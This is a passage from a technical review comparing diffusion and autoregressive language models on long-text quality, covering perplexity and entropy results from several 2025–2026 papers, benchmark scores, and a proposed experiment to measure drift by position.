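Each length has its own scale, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than those along a row. GPT-2 stayed closer to human text throughout, but its lead did not steadily widen. MDLM was 4.4 times as far from human text as GPT-2-large at 128 tokens and 2.9 times as far at 512. That could mean GPT-2 lost more quality than MDLM as the text got longer, but the ratio could also have fallen because CHORD has an upper limit, which compresses differences between texts that are very unlike human ones. Each score covers all the text up to that length, so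 the better text earlier on would dilute even a sharp decline near the end.

*Diffusion In Diffusion* (Ma, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested texts of up to 2,048 tokens. It argues that block diffusion makes short-sighted errors that accumulate over long sequences. Its method drafts a text in blocks of four tokens, masks the tokens that had the lowest probability when the sampler chose them, then fills them in again using the whole text as context. The table gives generative perplexities, and the last two columns divide each score by the autoregressive model's.

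| Method | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Ratio at 1,024 | Ratio at 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 14.1 | 13.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MDLM | 46.8 | 35.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Block diffusion, blocks of four | 25.7 | 23.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Ma and colleagues' method | 21.9 | 20.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Block diffusion's ratio stayed at about 1.8 as length increased, but it should have risen if errors accumulated faster than in autoregressive writing. Revising the whole text lowered perplexity by a similar proportion at both lengths. Revision therefore seems to help, but these results aren't evidence that it does so by preventing drift.

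All these models were trained on OpenWebText, but Ma and colleagues took the scores for the first three rows from an earlier paper. Their own best result at 2,048 tokens needed about 3,000 runs of the model, compared with about 2,000 for the autoregressive one. They also don't report entropy, which matters here because the autoregressive model's 14.1 is lower than the 17.1 that Franca and Tong measured for human text with the same scorer. A score that low suggests writing that is too predictable, so 14.1 is not necessarily better than 21.9.

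The scores also differ widely between papers. Franca and Tong's autoregressive model scored 35.3 and their MDLM 110.5, more than twice the values in Ma and colleagues' table. Different sampling settings are the most likely reason, and they make comparisons between papers unreliable.

Guo, Lu and colleagues tested the longest texts, up to 8,192 tokens. In *RangeSWA* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2026), they took ELF models trained on 1,024 tokens and had them write up to eight times as much. They also tried a modified version that needs no further training. It gives each token a detailed view of nearby text and summaries of distant text, and adjusts position numbers to stay within the range the model saw in training. These are the results for ELF-M:

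| Tokens | Perplexity, unmodified | Unigram entropy, unmodified | Repeated four-word phrases, unmodified | Perplexity, modified | Unigram entropy, modified | Repeated four-word phrases, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 21.9 | 5.19 | 3.7% | 21.5 | 5.20 | 3.6% |
| 2,048 | 52.4 | 5.52 | 0.5% | 25.6 | 5.56 | 1.8% |
| 4,096 | 218.2 | 5.34 | 0.1% | 28.8 | 5.91 | 1.4% |
| 8,192 | 3.8 | 0.80 | 95.1% | 32.1 | 6.21 | 1.2% |

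The unmodified model's text first became incoherent, then collapsed into repetition, which gave it a misleadingly low perplexity. The smallest model, ELF-B, reached a perplexity of 1.36 at 8,192 tokens, with an entropy of 0.94.

Denoising a whole sequence therefore doesn't guarantee good long text. But the failure seems to come more from unfamiliar lengths than from accumulated errors, since most of it disappeared when Guo and colleagues changed how the model handles positions and distant text, without retraining it. The remaining rise in perplexity, from 21.5 to 32.1, is harder to interpret. Unigram entropy also rises naturally with length, because a longer text has room for more different words, so a normal value at 1,024 tokens may be too low at 8,192.

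Guo and colleagues used GPT-2-large to score long texts in blocks of at most 1,024 tokens, so the scoring could not detect a contradiction between the first page and the last. They also did not test an autoregressive model, so the results don't show which approach handles long text better.

### Larger models on benchmark tests

*Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) compares larger models on standard tests. Qwen3-8B is autoregressive, and the others are diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each diffusion model's score is its best across several sampling settings.

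| | Qwen3-8B | Dream | LLaDA 1.5 | Fast-dLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.4% | 77.8% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 63.4% | 57.9% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 64.8% | 57.0% | 42.4% | 49.0% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 71.7% | 64.1% | 68.0% |
| Translation score | 58.2 | 45.6 | 54.9 | 43.6 |
| Sudoku | 8% | 75% | 28% | 1% |
| Computation for GSM8K answers, relative to Qwen3-8B | 1 | about 1,220 | about 1,310 | 1.7 |

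Qwen3-8B scored highest on every test except HumanEval and Sudoku. The models are similar in size but differ in training data and methods. Dream and Fast-dLLM, for instance, started from autoregressive models. The computation needed to generate an answer also differed greatly, because Dream and LLaDA 1.5 ran over the full sequence at every step. Fast-dLLM avoids most of this computation by working in blocks.

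Dream's large lead on Sudoku probably reflects a real advantage of writing in any order. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares masked diffusion and autoregressive models trained with matched architectures, sequence lengths and batch sizes, measuring the computation each needed to reach a target. Masked diffusion did better on Sudoku, where any square may depend on any other. But it could not reliably learn to infer a linear formula from a series of examples, while the autoregressive model learned this steadily. Neither task involves prose, so the results are weak evidence about essays or stories.

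Bertolani and colleagues also varied how many tokens Dream and LLaDA had for an answer, with the models filling in one token per step. Mathematics and programming scores mostly levelled off or fell beyond 256 to 512 tokens, although Dream kept improving on HumanEval. Translation got worse almost continuously as the number of tokens increased, which Bertolani and colleagues suggest may reflect errors accumulating over longer sequences.

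However, they changed the space available, not the amount of text the task required. A translated sentence might need 40 tokens even if the model has room for 1,024. In *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025), answers in a 1,024-token window typically contained only 200 to 300 tokens of content, followed by padding.

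Seo and colleagues offer a different explanation for the problems with large windows. They looked at a masked diffusion model's predictions when it had received a question but not yet filled in any of the answer. When the model was asked who Abraham Lincoln was, its top predictions for the first few positions included "president". About 25 positions later, they were mostly very common words and words copied from the question. On average, the 100 most common tokens received about half of the probability at distant positions.

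This measures quality by position, but it doesn't show drift, because the model had not written anything yet. Even a perfect model would give "the" a high probability as the 25th word of an unwritten answer. The guess does harm only if the sampler commits to it before the surrounding words exist, which may happen when the sampler fills in the most confident predictions first. Writing in blocks reduces this risk by keeping the sampler close to finished text. However, Seo and colleagues found that splitting a window into more blocks made the text worse if the total number of steps stayed the same.

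### How to design a decisive comparison

None of the studies described here plots quality by position for both kinds of model at matched overall quality. An experiment that did so would start by training an autoregressive model, a whole-sequence diffusion model and a block diffusion model of the same size on the same data. The training texts would be as long as the longest texts in the test, to avoid the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw.

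Researchers could compare autoregressive and diffusion models trained with the same amount of compute to learn which method a developer should choose. These models would probably still differ in quality, and one that writes badly from the first sentence might seem steadier only because its quality had less room to fall. To isolate drift, researchers could make a second comparison between versions whose first 200 tokens get equal ratings.

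Each model would then write texts of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens from the same short human openings. All would sample from their full probabilities in 64-bit arithmetic, then again with truncation adjusted to give equal entropy. Readers would rate 200-token passages from fixed positions and see the preceding text so that they could notice contradictions. Rating whole texts would confuse a decline in quality with the greater chance that a longer text contains at least one mistake.

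Swapping human and model-written prefixes, as He and colleagues did, would test whether a model's own text causes any decline in ratings. If it does, ratings after the model's own prefixes should fall further behind ratings after human ones as the prefixes get longer. If ratings fall equally after both, the model has trouble with long contexts whoever wrote them. Supporters of diffusion would expect the gap to grow for the autoregressive model but not for the diffusion models, and sceptics about drift would expect it to stay roughly constant for all of them. Block diffusion might fall in between, since it can't revise finished blocks.

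Whole-sequence diffusion needs a different swap because it has no finished prefix during generation. The researchers could stop it halfway through denoising and measure how well it fills the remaining blanks, then repeat the test on human text with blanks in the same places. *MemDLM* made a similar comparison, and the new experiment would repeat it at each length.

Varying the number of denoising steps would help separate sampler error from model error. Each diffusion model could fill in eight tokens per step, then two, then one. If a decline disappeared at one token per step, filling in tokens in parallel probably caused it. If it remained, the model's predictions would be the more likely cause. Researchers would also have to report the total computation, because a diffusion model that needs 1,000 times as much might be a poor choice even if its text never drifted.

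The experiment would need far more ratings than anyone has collected. Liu and colleagues' 20 GPT-2 pairs gave a margin of error of about 34 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take roughly 900 pairs for each model at each length, and detecting a small change between two lengths would take more. An automatic judge could do most of the rating, but the researchers would have to check its ratings against people's at every length, because a judge that agrees with readers about 200-token passages may still miss a contradiction between statements 6,000 tokens apart.
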